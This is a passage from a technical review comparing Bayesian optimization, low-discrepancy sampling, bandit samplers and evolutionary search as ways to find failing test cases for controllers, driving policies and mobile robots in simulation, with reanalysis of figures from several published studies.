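Suppose a failure requires parameter 39 to be above 0.6 and parameter 40 to be below 0.4. Random sampling tests that combination about once in six runs. A plain Halton sequence first reaches it on run 1,103, because the two values start out nearly equal and move apart by only 6/167 with each pass through parameter 40's range. If the same two parameters were listed first, the sequence would use bases 2 and 3 for them and cover their combinations evenly within a few dozen runs. The order of the parameters can therefore determine whether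 the search finds the failure.

The number of tests needed for fully even coverage also grows extremely fast with the number of parameters. If each parameter's range is cut into as many equal slices as its Halton base, every combination of slices receives exactly one test per cycle. The length of a cycle is the product of the bases, which is 30 tests for three parameters and about 6.5 billion for ten. Scrambling the digits breaks up the diagonal lines but doesn't shorten the cycle.

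A Sobol sequence still spreads points evenly along each individual parameter, so it may help when failures depend on only one or two. When many parameters influence failures, it has little advantage over random points. Doumont and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable, using a Sobol sequence as the "random search" baseline in their experiments on problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters.

### Length scales that grow with the number of parameters

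The correlations in the table above collapse because the length scale stays at 0.5 while the distances grow. Typical distances grow with the square root of d, so Hvarfner and colleagues make the length scale grow at the same rate. They give each length scale this prior:

ln ℓ ~ Normal(√2 + ½ ln d, variance 3)

Its most likely value is about 0.205√d, which is 0.65 for 10 parameters, 1.3 for 40 and 2.0 for 100. Repeating the correlation calculation with that value gives:

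exp(−(d/6) / (2 × 0.042d)) = exp(−1.99) ≈ 0.14

The number of parameters, d, cancels, so two random tests have a correlation of 0.14 whether there are 2 parameters or 6,392. At that correlation, one past test helps very little in predicting the result of a new one, but a few hundred together can show which way the margin slopes.

Hvarfner and colleagues compared ordinary BO, with this change and little else, with TuRBO, CMA-ES and several methods designed for many parameters. They used five problems with 124 to 6,392 parameters. Ordinary BO was clearly the best on two and among the top two on the other three.

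Other teams have had similar results with different settings. Papenmeier and colleagues use no prior and start each length scale at √d/10, which is long enough for the software to start adjusting it. Their results are comparable to those of Hvarfner and colleagues. They also describe independent work by Xu and Zhe (2024), who start from random length scales between 0.001 and 30. The average is about 15, and at that value two random tests would have a correlation of 0.09 even with 6,392 parameters.

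Doumont and colleagues went further and used a linear model. They first mapped the box-shaped search space onto a sphere so that the model wouldn't choose only corners. This approach matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters. They suggest it works because BO mostly tests small areas, where even a complicated function is nearly linear.

These results make it somewhat less clear why TuRBO beat ordinary BO on the 40-parameter transmission. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) added trust regions to BO with the longer length scales and a numerically stable form of expected improvement. The trust regions made no difference on the problems they tried. Giving TuRBO the longer length scales generally improved it. Ordinary BO may therefore have failed on the transmission because of its length scale, and a trust region may be only one way to compensate.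 This is a guess, because Ramezani and colleagues ran their experiments two years before Hvarfner and colleagues published the new prior.

The fix may not carry over to falsification, because using a long length scale means assuming that the problem is simple. Papenmeier and colleagues note that if the function varies quickly, the GP needs a short length scale and then can't model the whole box. They also warn that two of the most popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length scales. A GP with a length scale of 1.3 would smooth over a safety margin that dips below zero only in a small pocket of the box.

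The ranking of the methods also depends on the benchmark. It was nearly the same across the six problems in *BO-Arena*, but on each of three synthetic functions from the same literature, a different method won by a wide margin. In the six problems, the goal is to find a better design, statistical model, route or controller rather than a failing test, so they don't show how often BO with longer length scales would find a failing test.

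### The lowest margin and any failure

Pedrielli and colleagues point out that a tester only needs to find a failing test, not the one with the lowest margin. This difference can favour either Bayesian optimization or random sampling, and a small change to the requirement can decide which looks better.

Suppose a test's margin is the average of 40 parameters, each between 0 and 1, minus 0.4, and the test fails when the margin is negative. The average of 40 uniform random values has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.046, so about 1.4% of random tests fail. Random sampling would find its first failure after about 70 runs and around 14 failures in 1,000. The lowest margin in those 1,000 runs would be about −0.05, while the lowest possible margin is −0.4, with every parameter at zero. A BO method that reached that point would score eight times better on an optimization benchmark that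 compares the lowest margins found, but both methods would have shown that the policy can fail.

If the average had to stay above 0.3 instead of 0.4, only a few random tests in a million would fail, so random sampling would almost certainly find no failures in 1,000 runs. A search that used a surrogate to follow the slope downhill would still find a failure, because the slope is the same. The two versions have the same number of parameters and the same margin shape, and differ only in p.

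An optimizer can also make a lot of progress without finding a failure. If BO lowers the worst margin from 5.0 to 0.2 and random sampling lowers it only to 1.0, BO clearly wins on an optimization benchmark, but neither method has found a failure because both margins are still above zero. Random sampling can also hit a small region of failures while BO is stuck in a local minimum just above zero.

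### How BO could win with 100 sensor readings

BO's success on the braking car, with 100 sensor readings as parameters, seems to contradict most of this section. The explanation below is an inference from how the car's controller works, and no experiment here has confirmed it.

The controller is linear and readings that are too high all push the car towards the obstacle, so we can simplify by assuming that only the average of the 100 sensor errors matters. Each error lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.029 m in a random test. If p was 0.5%, which is about the lowest value that fits the random searches' results, a collision would need an average error of about 0.074 m.

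Suppose a method sets every reading to its highest or lowest value at random. The errors still tend to cancel, but each one is as large as possible, so their average varies more than under uniform sampling, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The car would collide whenever at least 58 of the 100 readings were high, which happens in 6.7% of such tests. That is 13 times the assumed rate for uniform random sampling, even though the method uses no information about which direction is dangerous.

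A surrogate can add to this by learning the direction. It wouldn't have to learn much, since choosing the dangerous extreme for 58 of the 100 readings would cause a collision every time. A linear function of 100 readings has 101 coefficients, so a budget of 250 runs is enough to estimate them roughly. This is close to an ideal case for BO with many parameters because the margin slopes in a consistent direction, many small effects add up, and failures lie towards the extremes.

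BO seems to have used only part of this advantage, since even its worst collisions were very mild. Testing near the boundary can't be the whole explanation, because searching a compressed space also pushes many tests there, yet it found fewer collisions on the braking car than running BO on all 100 readings. This is probably because the random matrix raises some readings while lowering others, which makes it hard to push them all in the same direction.

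Running corner-random sampling on the same car would show how much of BO's advantage came from testing extreme values alone.

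## How do Gaussian-process and low-discrepancy samplers compare in driving simulators?

A single run in a realistic driving simulator can take a minute or more, so saving runs matters more here than on control benchmarks, where a simulation often takes a fraction of a second. At least four driving studies compare BO with some form of random search. BO clearly led in two of them, but in one it started from random runs that weren't counted in its budget, and in the other the method called "random search" wasn't random sampling.

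### A neural controller and three obstacles

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues tested a small simulated car that has to follow a winding track to its end without hitting any of three obstacles. A neural network trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, drives the car from a sensor image of 100 by 50 pixels and makes one decision per second. Each test is a placement of the three obstacles, which have two coordinates each, so the search space has d = 6 dimensions.

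The study ran 20 searches with each of eight falsifiers, continuing each search until the car failed. Five of the eight are versions of the study's own method, which grows a tree of tests by changing some of the obstacles in earlier tests. The table leaves out one of those versions. A control loop is one decision by the network, so the number of loops measures how much driving was simulated. The last column is calculated from the other two.

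| Method | Mean tests to first failure | Mean control loops | Loops per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 182 | 11,564 | 64 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 | 52 |
| BO | 123 | 7,901 | 64 |
| Unguided tree, replaces obstacles at random | 135 | 7,192 | 53 |
| Unguided tree, moves obstacles slightly | 134 | 6,537 | 49 |
| Tree that always extends the test nearest to failure | 116 | 5,503 | 48 |
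| Tree that also explores (RRT) | 89 | 4,524 | 51 |

Uniform sampling's average of 182 tests implies a base failure rate p of about 0.55%. BO needed a third fewer tests, but that difference could easily be chance. The number of random tests to the first failure has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so the standard error over 20 searches is 182/√20, about 41 tests. If BO's counts vary in the same way, its standard error is about 28. The difference is then 59 tests with a standard error of 49. With 20 searches each, two identical random samplers would differ by a factor of 1.5 or more about one time in five. Elimelech and colleagues would have needed roughly 100 searches per method, or about 30,000 simulations in total, to detect a difference of that size reliably.

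The BO average that Elimelech and colleagues report, 123.14, is also odd, because the average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, as every other average in their table is. It may be a misprint for 123.15, but 123.14 would also fit an average of 7 or 14 searches. If some BO searches were dropped because they ran too long, BO's true average would be higher and its advantage smaller.

BO's gain was modest, even though this problem, with six parameters and rare failures, resembles the small control tasks where BO did well. One likely reason is that the three obstacles are interchangeable. Reordering them gives the same road but a different point in the parameter box, so each failure appears in six places, and an ordinary GP has to model each place separately. The margin was also hard to model. Its usual formula wasn't well defined for this task, so Elimelech and colleagues used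 the distance to a collision, which has a kink wherever the nearest of the three obstacles changes. They fitted a single GP to it with a software package's default settings.

The genetic algorithm used the same distance and did no better than uniform sampling. It kept only four tests per generation, two made by combining earlier tests and two by moving obstacles slightly. That is a very small population, so the result is weak evidence about evolutionary search in general.

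### What reusing a simulation saves

The unguided tree that replaces obstacles at random has no surrogate and doesn't use the margin, yet it needed slightly fewer control loops than BO. It saves work by reusing the start of an earlier simulation. If the car passes three obstacles and the next test moves only the last one, the network receives the same images and makes the same decisions until that obstacle's old or new position comes within sensor range. The simulator can therefore resume from that moment instead of simulating the whole drive again.

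BO used 32% fewer control loops than uniform sampling because it ran fewer tests of the same length. The tree used 38% fewer because it ran 26% fewer tests and each was 16% shorter. Reusing simulations can explain only the shorter tests. The 16% doesn't reliably measure the effect of reuse, because the genetic algorithm's tests were about as short, and Elimelech and colleagues say only their own method reuses simulations.

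The drop from 182 tests to 135 is probably luck. If the tree replaces some of a test's uniformly placed obstacles with new uniformly placed ones, the resulting test is also uniform, so it fails with the same probability p. The tree's average is then a second estimate of how uniform sampling performs. Averaging the two gives about 159 tests, which reduces BO's advantage from a factor of 1.5 to 1.3.

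The RRT version has better evidence. It extends the tests nearest to failure 80% of the time and explores otherwise, and it used 61% fewer control loops than uniform sampling, a factor of 2.6. With 20 searches each, chance alone would produce a factor of at least 1.9 only about one time in twenty. But this was the best of five versions, so the result somewhat overstates its advantage. Extending earlier tests requires a simulator that can save its state and resume from it exactly.

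### Weather, traffic and camera faults in CARLA

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares samplers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network drives the car using three cameras, and a separate radar system can brake in an emergency. Each scene has seven parameters: road segment, rain, cloud, time of day, traffic density, camera blur and camera occlusion.

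They tried three samplers that ignore past results (uniform random, Halton and a grid) and two that use them. Random neighbourhood search draws a random scene and, if it is risky, samples scenes in a small box around it until it has collected six neighbours, then goes back to random scenes. Guided BO fits a GP and picks the scene with the highest upper bound on the risk, which is the same rule as picking the lowest lower bound on a margin. It searches only near the previous scene, so rain and cloud, for example, can change by at most 5 percentage points at a time.

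Each sampler produced 250 scenes. The last column multiplies the share of high-risk scenes by the number of scenes completed in an hour.

| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Minutes for 250 scenes | Scenes in 60 minutes | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 66% | 323 | 47 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 | 51 | 36 |
| Grid | 56% | 309 | 49 | 27 |
| Random neighbourhood search | 83% | 332 | 46 | 38 |
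| Guided BO | 92% | 897 | 19 | 17 |

Guided BO found 1.4 times as many high-risk scenes as random sampling. Two-thirds of the random scenes were high-risk, so even a perfect method could have found only 1.5 times as many. Per hour, guided BO found about half as many as random sampling.

Guided BO took over two minutes longer per scene than random sampling. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the delay to the GP, because the time needed to fit one grows with the cube of the number of scenes. But a desktop computer can solve a GP's equations for a few hundred scenes in well under a second, so this can't explain the whole delay. The software was probably inefficient, and a better implementation might eliminate most of the delay.

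Guided BO also had an advantage because its GP started with results from the random sampler, and those runs aren't counted in its budget of 250. If it used all 250 random scenes, including them would give 395 high-risk scenes in 500 runs, or 79%, which is 1.2 times the random sampler's rate.

Halton sampling's lead of 5 percentage points over random sampling could be due to chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 4 points. The ranking of the simple samplers also changed with the starting conditions. When Ramakrishna and colleagues ran 50 scenes from each of five starting points, grid sampling found more high-risk scenes than random or Halton sampling.

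A scene counts as high-risk if its risk score exceeds 0.65, which doesn't necessarily mean the policy failed. The score adds an estimate of the collision hazard, based on factors such as rain and camera faults, to penalties for running red lights, running stop signs and leaving the route. Only 5% of an earlier set of scenes exceeded the threshold, but 66% of the new random scenes did, so the new scenes were evidently much harsher. A stricter threshold would have lowered p and left a surrogate more room to improve on random sampling.

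Actual violations were much rarer, because the controller was well trained and the emergency braking worked. The ranking also changes on this measure. Random neighbourhood search found the most scenes with violations, followed by guided BO and Halton. A tester looking for real failures would have done better with random neighbourhood search, which is simpler than guided BO and ran almost as fast as random sampling.

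Guided BO scored highest for diversity, mostly because of how Ramakrishna and colleagues defined it. They grouped each sampler's scenes into clusters and measured how much the average risk varied between clusters. Scenes spread evenly over the parameter ranges don't form distinct clusters, so random and Halton sampling were bound to score low. Guided BO moves in small steps, which produces clusters of similar scenes.

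The searches showed that the car struggled in heavy rain at dusk. After Ramakrishna and colleagues retrained the network with 50 high-risk scenes from random neighbourhood search, the number of scenes with violations fell from 11 to 6 out of 80. The conditions they identified cover half the range of rain and half the range of time of day, so a quarter of uniform random scenes would also meet them.

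### Samplers that learn one parameter at a time

A method can learn from earlier runs without fitting a GP. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, describe two such samplers for VerifAI, a falsification toolkit that works with Scenic, a language for describing random traffic scenes. Both divide each parameter's range into equal buckets and keep track of which buckets produce failures. The cross-entropy sampler concentrates on the buckets that have done well so far. The bandit sampler also favours buckets it has rarely tried, and for each parameter it picks the bucket with the highest value of

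Q = (share of the bucket's tests that failed) + √(2 ln t / T)

where t is the total number of tests so far and T is the number in that bucket. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has 5 failures in 20 tests and another has none in 5. The first scores 0.25 + 0.68 = 0.93 and the second scores 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries the second bucket again despite its lack of failures.

This takes almost no computation and needs only a pass or fail result. But the samplers treat each parameter separately, so they can't learn which combinations cause failures. Suppose the car crashes if another vehicle is fast and close, or slow and far away, but not otherwise. Every speed and every distance then has about the same failure rate, so neither sampler has a basis for favoring particular values.

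Viswanadha and colleagues ran Halton, cross-entropy and bandit sampling on seven CARLA scenarios, such as an unprotected left turn or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each sampler had 30 minutes per scenario. A test failed if the centres of the car and another vehicle came within 5 metres of each other, so near misses counted as failures. The bandit sampler found more failures than the Halton sampler and slightly fewer than the cross-entropy sampler, but its failures were more varied than the cross-entropy sampler's. The paper gives the counts only in a bar chart. The comparison did not include BO or uniform random sampling.

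Running five simulations at once made a bigger difference than most search algorithms do. It multiplied the number of tests completed in 30 minutes by 2.7 to 5.0, depending on the scenario. Basic BO can't do this because it needs each result before choosing the next test.

In another of their experiments, five other vehicles approached an intersection, and the goal was to make the tested car come too close to all five in one run. When only a run with all five near misses counted as a failure, the cross-entropy sampler never found one. The bandit sampler, whose scoring gave partial credit for fewer near misses, found such a run when it ran simulations in parallel and was given priorities for the vehicles.

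### Halton sampling and misread road pictures

The strongest claim for low-discrepancy sampling in driving comes from Dreossi and colleagues, who tested the car detector described earlier by varying 14 picture parameters. They used single images, without a driving policy or trajectory. In 10,000 images, uniform random sampling found 103 that the detector misread, and Halton sampling found 287.

Better coverage doesn't explain a threefold difference in the number of failures found. It doesn't change the expected share of tests that fail, and with 10,000 tests the random count should be accurate to within about 20. Dreossi and colleagues also report that uniform sampling took 30 seconds to find one misread image, while Halton sampling took 92. They explain that more varied failures take more attempts, but this contradicts Halton's higher failure count. The two samplers may have covered different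 ranges, or one set of figures may be mislabelled. Either way, these results aren't good evidence that Halton sampling finds more failures.

In the same experiment, Dreossi and colleagues also tried a simple form of learning. They collected misread images by random sampling and used their common features to narrow the search. The most common features included unusual cars, such as a yellow Corvette, and cluttered backgrounds, such as an indoor car park. The narrowed search found 329 misread images in 10,000, about three times as many as uniform sampling, although this comparison doesn't count the random images used to find the common features.

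The sampling method mattered less for retraining. Adding misread images from uniform sampling raised the detector's precision on various sets of difficult images by 14.4 percentage points on average, compared with 16.1 for those from Halton sampling. Recall improved by 14.6 points with both.

### Steering the other vehicles

Many dangerous situations depend on what other drivers do, so some falsifiers search over the paths of other vehicles. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts with recorded traffic scenes and alters the path of one nearby vehicle. The parameters are changes to that vehicle's starting position, heading and speed, along with its acceleration and change of curvature at each time step. The software then rewrites the recorded laser-scanner data to match the new path and feeds it to the self-driving system.

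They tested a planner called P3 on scenes from a validation set of 409. BO used a GP with 20 starting runs.

| Method | Runs per scene | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes, unaltered | – | 8.5% |
| BO | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| NES (estimates the slope from many runs) | 400 | 19.1% |
| "Random search" | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD (estimates the slope from few runs) | 100 | 14.6% |

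This is BO's best result in a driving simulator. BO caused collisions in nearly twice as many scenes as "random search" and in more scenes than the genetic algorithm, which had over 20 times as many runs. The lead may be larger, because Wang and colleagues report 32.0% elsewhere for what appears to be the same experiment, with every other measurement identical.

But "random search" here is a local search. It changes one randomly chosen parameter by a fixed step, keeps the change if the score gets worse for the car, and otherwise steps in the opposite direction. To keep the altered paths physically possible, Wang and colleagues had already drawn about 200,000 random paths per vehicle and discarded the implausible ones. They could easily have added a uniform-sampling baseline by running 75 of the remaining paths, chosen at random.

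The margin mattered at least as much as the search method. When Wang and colleagues scored tests by the closest distance to the car, the collision rate was 13.5%. It rose to 32.0% when the score combined a collision cost with how far the car's plan departed from the human driver's path. A BO method with a poor margin can therefore do worse than a simple local search with a good one.

Altering two vehicles instead of one raised the collision rate only slightly, from 32.0% to 33.5%, and altering five lowered it to 26.9%. More vehicles should create more opportunities for a collision, so the search must have become less effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible combinations of paths were harder to find.

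These tests are also open-loop. The system receives one second of data and plans the next five seconds, and the test records a collision if the car would hit something by following that plan unchanged. A real car would keep replanning and might avoid some of those collisions.

In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) let the car react. They tested AIM-BEV, a neural policy that is trained to imitate an expert driver and receives a perfect overhead map instead of camera images. On 80 CARLA routes, they searched for steering and acceleration commands that would make one, two or four other vehicles cause a collision while staying on the road and avoiding each other. Each vehicle has two commands at each of 80 time steps, so d is 160, 320 or 640. Every method had 180 seconds of computing time per route. The last column is calculated from the average time per run.

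| Method | 160 parameters | 320 parameters | 640 parameters | Overall | Runs in 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 130 |
| BO | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 104 |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 130 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 129 |
| KING | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 95 |

BO and random search did equally well. With 80 routes per column, a gap of 5 percentage points is only four routes. SimBA, the local search that Wang and colleagues call "random search", did about as well here as actual random search. That makes it a little less likely that their baseline was unusually weak, although the two problems are quite different.

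The high scores don't show how widely the routes differed. Random search needed an average of only 9.7 seconds, or about seven runs, to reach a collision on half of the routes. If every route were equally easy, p would be nearly 10%, and 130 runs would almost always find a collision. But random search failed in a third of its searches. Some routes must therefore have had failure rates so high that no surrogate was needed, while others had rates so low that 130 runs usually weren't enough.

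BO had little chance of learning anything useful on the hard routes, where the budget allowed about 87 runs to search 640 parameters. Even a linear model would have 641 coefficients to fit. On the braking car, BO had 250 runs for 100 parameters.

KING's own method found collisions in 198 of 240 searches, compared with 160 for random search, which shows that many of the missed collisions were possible. It uses simple equations for how a car moves to calculate, from a single run, how each command would change the distance between the vehicles. This gives it up to 640 slopes per run, while a GP receives one number. The calculation leaves out how the tested policy would respond to each change, so the policy can remain a black box, but the tester needs a model of how the other vehicles move.

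Some of these collisions may not be the policy's fault. When Hanselmann and colleagues ran KING's four-vehicle scenarios with a rule-based expert that had full knowledge of the traffic, the expert couldn't avoid a collision in about 20% of them. KING also caused collisions in at least 80% of scenarios for TransFuser, which drives using cameras and a laser scanner, but the comparison with BO and random search covers only AIM-BEV.

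### How much room the tests left for BO

In two of the four comparisons, random search already did so well that BO could not have gained much.

| Study | Random's score | BO's score | BO's gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimelech and colleagues | 182 tests to first failure | 123 tests | 1.5 | 182 |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | 66% of scenes | 92% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14.7% of scenes (local search) | 28.5% | 1.9 | 6.8 |
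| Hanselmann and colleagues | 66.7% of searches | 65.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The obstacle course is the only case where uniform sampling is known to have a low failure rate, so it had by far the most room for a large gain. On small control tasks and toy problems with rare failures, GP methods sometimes found many times as many failures as random sampling. On the obstacle course, they found at most 1.5 times as many, and may have found no more than random sampling did. However, the GP used default settings and had to learn each arrangement of obstacles six times, once for each order in which the obstacles could be listed. A tester could remove these duplicates by always listing the obstacles in the order the car meets them. The tester could also fit a separate GP to the distance from each obstacle, as Ghosh and colleagues did with the clauses of a requirement.

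Simple local methods, which use earlier tests to guide the search without fitting a surrogate, had mixed results. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SimBA, under the name "random search", caused collisions in only about half as many scenes as BO, but it did about as well as BO in tests by Hanselmann and colleagues. Random neighbourhood search found more high-risk scenes per hour than any other sampler in its comparison, and the RRT version of the tree search needed fewer tests than BO on the obstacle course. Line search also did well on the 40-parameter transmission.

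## Does evolutionary search find more failures than random sampling for vehicles and mobile robots?

Evolutionary search is popular for testing vehicles and mobile robots partly because roads and rooms can't all be described with the same number of parameters. A road may have five bends or fifteen, and evolutionary search can handle both because it works by cutting and splicing test cases. Published comparisons usually report that evolutionary search finds more failures than random search. In the comparison with the fullest figures, though, random search found failures at least as often per simulation, and it found fewer in total because it ran fewer than half as many simulations.

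### How a road or an obstacle map evolves

*A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) describes AmbieGen, an open-source tool that represents each test as a list of pieces. Each piece of a road is either a straight of 5 to 50 metres or a left or right turn of 5 to 85 degrees. For a mobile robot, the tool divides a 50 by 50 metre room into 50 strips and puts one wall in each. Each wall has a direction, a length and a position, so the 50 walls give d = 150.

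AmbieGen scores each test by its fitness, which rises as the test gets closer to causing a failure. Fitness is therefore a safety margin with the sign reversed. The search runs as follows:

1. Create a population of random tests. For roads, AmbieGen makes long runs of straight pieces unlikely, because they rarely cause trouble.
2. Compute the fitness of each test.
3. Draw two tests at random and keep the better one as a parent. Repeat until there are enough parents.
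4. Cut two parents at the same point and swap their tails (crossover).
5. Change a value in some of the children, swap two of their pieces, or shuffle several (mutation).
6. Pool the parents and children, keep the best, and return to step 3.

Suppose one parent is the road "straight 20 m, left 30°, right 40°, straight 10 m" and the other is "right 70°, straight 30 m, left 80°". If the cut comes after the second piece, one child is "straight 20 m, left 30°, left 80°". Its continuous left turn of 110 degrees may push a car out of its lane even if neither parent did. Some children are invalid because the road crosses itself or leaves the map. AmbieGen gives every invalid road a fitness of zero, so the search can't favor the ones that are nearly valid.

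AmbieGen can also optimize two objectives at once, a test's fitness and how much it differs from its parent, using NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective genetic algorithm. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. NSGA-II first keeps the tests that no other test dominates, which form the Pareto front. When it can keep only some of the tests in a front, it keeps those whose scores are farthest from their neighbours' scores.

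Many-objective evolutionary searches give each safety requirement its own fitness function, so that the search doesn't concentrate on one easily broken requirement. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), the two evolutionary baselines use a population size equal to the number of requirements.

### Screening tests with a cheap model

Evolutionary search evaluates many tests. AmbieGen's longest road search evaluates 100,000, which would take weeks in a driving simulator. AmbieGen therefore models a simplified car with a few equations of motion and uses the car's greatest distance from the lane centre as the fitness. The whole search takes about 23 minutes, or 14 milliseconds per road. For the robot, the fitness is the length of the shortest route to the goal, which a path planner computes from a map of all the walls. AmbieGen uses the full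 simulator only for the tests that the search returns.

Other methods fit a fast surrogate model to simulator runs and use it to screen each generation. Suppose a generation has 1,000 tests, of which 50 would fail. A model that flags 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the passes would select 135 tests for simulation, and 40 of them would fail. This raises the failure rate per simulation from 5% to about 30%. The other ten failures would never reach the simulator, and if the model misses a whole type of failure, the search won't find it however many generations it runs.

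SAMOTA (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) combines a many-objective search with several surrogates that predict how badly a test would violate each requirement. Some surrogates cover the whole parameter space, and others cover only a promising part of it. According to *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023), methods of this type accept the surrogates' predictions when they are similar and run the simulator when they differ widely. For example, if three surrogates predict that a car will pass a pedestrian at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, the search can use 2 metres and skip the simulation, but predictions of 0.3, 2.0 and 4.1 metres would send the test to the simulator. This resembles a GP's use of uncertainty, with disagreement between models in place of a computed variance.

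Surrogates of this kind suit tests that a short list of numbers can describe. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* presents MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to choose what happens next while the simulation runs. Its tests can be sequences of up to 2,500 actions. The paper excludes SAMOTA from its comparison because no surrogate could be expected to predict the outcome of such a long sequence accurately. MORLOT detected significantly more violations than both random search and the many-objective evolutionary methods.

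A fast model can screen random tests just as well as evolved ones. In the example above, the filter would help as much with 1,000 uniform random tests that had the same failure rate. To measure what breeding adds, researchers have to compare evolutionary search with a random search that uses the same fast model, as AmbieGen's experiments do.

### AmbieGen against random search

For the road tests, Humeniuk and colleagues gave each method two hours for search and simulation combined, and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. The car drove in BeamNG, a realistic driving simulator, and a test failed if more than 85% of the car left its lane. They also ran Frenetic, the tool that did best in a 2021 competition for road generators. The last column is calculated from the others.

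| Method | Roads submitted | Valid roads | Failures | Failures per valid road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 150 | 138 | 14 | 10% |
| Frenetic | 190 | 136 | 14 | 10% |
| Random search | 87 | 65 | 8 | 12% |

AmbieGen found 1.75 times as many failures in the same time, but random search did slightly better per simulation. (A later paper on the tool, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *AmbieGen*, puts random search at 9 failures, which would raise its rate to 14%.)

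Random search ran fewer simulations because it submitted only the best road from each batch of 5,090 random roads it scored with the fast model. AmbieGen scored about as many roads per batch but submitted its whole Pareto front, around seven roads. At the speed of the longer searches, scoring 5,090 roads takes about 70 seconds, so random search probably spent more than half of its two hours scoring roads rather than running simulations. If it had submitted the best seven roads from each batch, it would have run about as many simulations as AmbieGen. Random search's failure rate would probably have fallen by an unknown amount, since the lower-ranked roads are probably less dangerous than the best one.

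The robot experiment may have the same problem. A simulated Pioneer robot with a laser scanner had to cross a room without getting stuck. AmbieGen found an average of 9 failures and random search found 2, again over 30 repetitions. This time the two hours covered only the search, and the simulations ran afterwards. Humeniuk and colleagues don't report how many maps each method sent to the simulator. A search of 20,000 maps took about 40 minutes, so three searches would fit into two hours. If each method submitted as many tests per search as it did for roads, AmbieGen sent about 21 maps and random search sent 3. Random search would then have the higher failure rate, with 2 failures in 3 maps compared with AmbieGen's 9 in 21.

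Evolutionary search clearly improved scores on the simplified model. The longest route that random search forced the robot to take averaged 159 metres, compared with 252 for AmbieGen with two objectives and 278 with fitness as its only objective. On the road, the simplified car strayed at most 9 units from the lane centre under random search and 16 or 17 under AmbieGen. These results compare the worst margins found on a stand-in for the simulator, a measure that favours an optimizer. A 278-metre route should be harder than a 159-metre one, but the robot may get stuck on either.

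Another version of AmbieGen evolved roads using the real simulator instead of the fast model, with a population of 25 and four children per generation. It found significantly fewer failures than ordinary AmbieGen. Judging by the published effect sizes, it also found fewer than random search with the fast model, with hardly any overlap between the two methods' failure counts. Each simulation took about 40 seconds, so two hours allowed fewer than 40 generations. Using the fast model therefore made more difference to the number of failures found than choosing between evolutionary and random search.

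Neither experiment includes plain uniform sampling, in which every valid random test is run in the simulator. In the road experiment, two hours would have allowed about 180 such runs, so uniform sampling would have matched AmbieGen if about 8% of valid random roads caused a failure. That rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* turns AmbieGen's simplified car into a benchmark and sets the permitted distance from the road at 4.40 so that uniform random search succeeds in fewer than 20% of its 300-run searches. This puts the base failure rate p below 0.07% and the maximum possible gain for any method above 1,300.

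### Learning to build difficult mazes

Evolutionary search starts slowly if the tests in its first population are easy. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, tried to fix this with RIGAA, an extension of AmbieGen. They train a neural network to build a map one strip at a time and reward it for making the robot's route longer. For roads, they reward it based on how far a simplified car strays from the lane. The trained network then generates part of the first population, random generation supplies the rest, and evolution proceeds as before.

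RIGAA was also tested on a four-legged "Ant" robot, which is more relevant here than the Pioneer because its controller was trained with reinforcement learning. The Ant had to cross a maze of 40 walls, so the search space had 120 dimensions (d = 120). RIGAA's test suites scored 20% better than those of NSGA-II with a random start. On roads in BeamNG, they scored 12% better, and RIGAA found 24% more failures than AmbieGen and 83% more than Frenetic.

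These headline results compare RIGAA with other search tools, not with random sampling. Multiplying RIGAA's gain over AmbieGen by AmbieGen's gain over random search wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the tools' rankings aren't stable enough across experiments. The two RIGAA percentages imply that AmbieGen found about 1.5 times as many failures as Frenetic, but the two tied in the earlier experiment.

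Training the network used no simulator runs, because the rewards came from the models that need little computation, but it did take tuning. With the default exploration setting, the network kept repeating one pattern and produced similar tests. Too much exploration made training unstable, and the network sometimes failed to beat a random generator.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) reports that RIGAA came second in a competition for road generators, behind CRAG and ahead of WOGAN. CRAG had the highest "feature map coverage", a measure of how many different kinds of test a tool produces. The ranking only compares the tools with each other, so it can't show how much any of them gains over random sampling.

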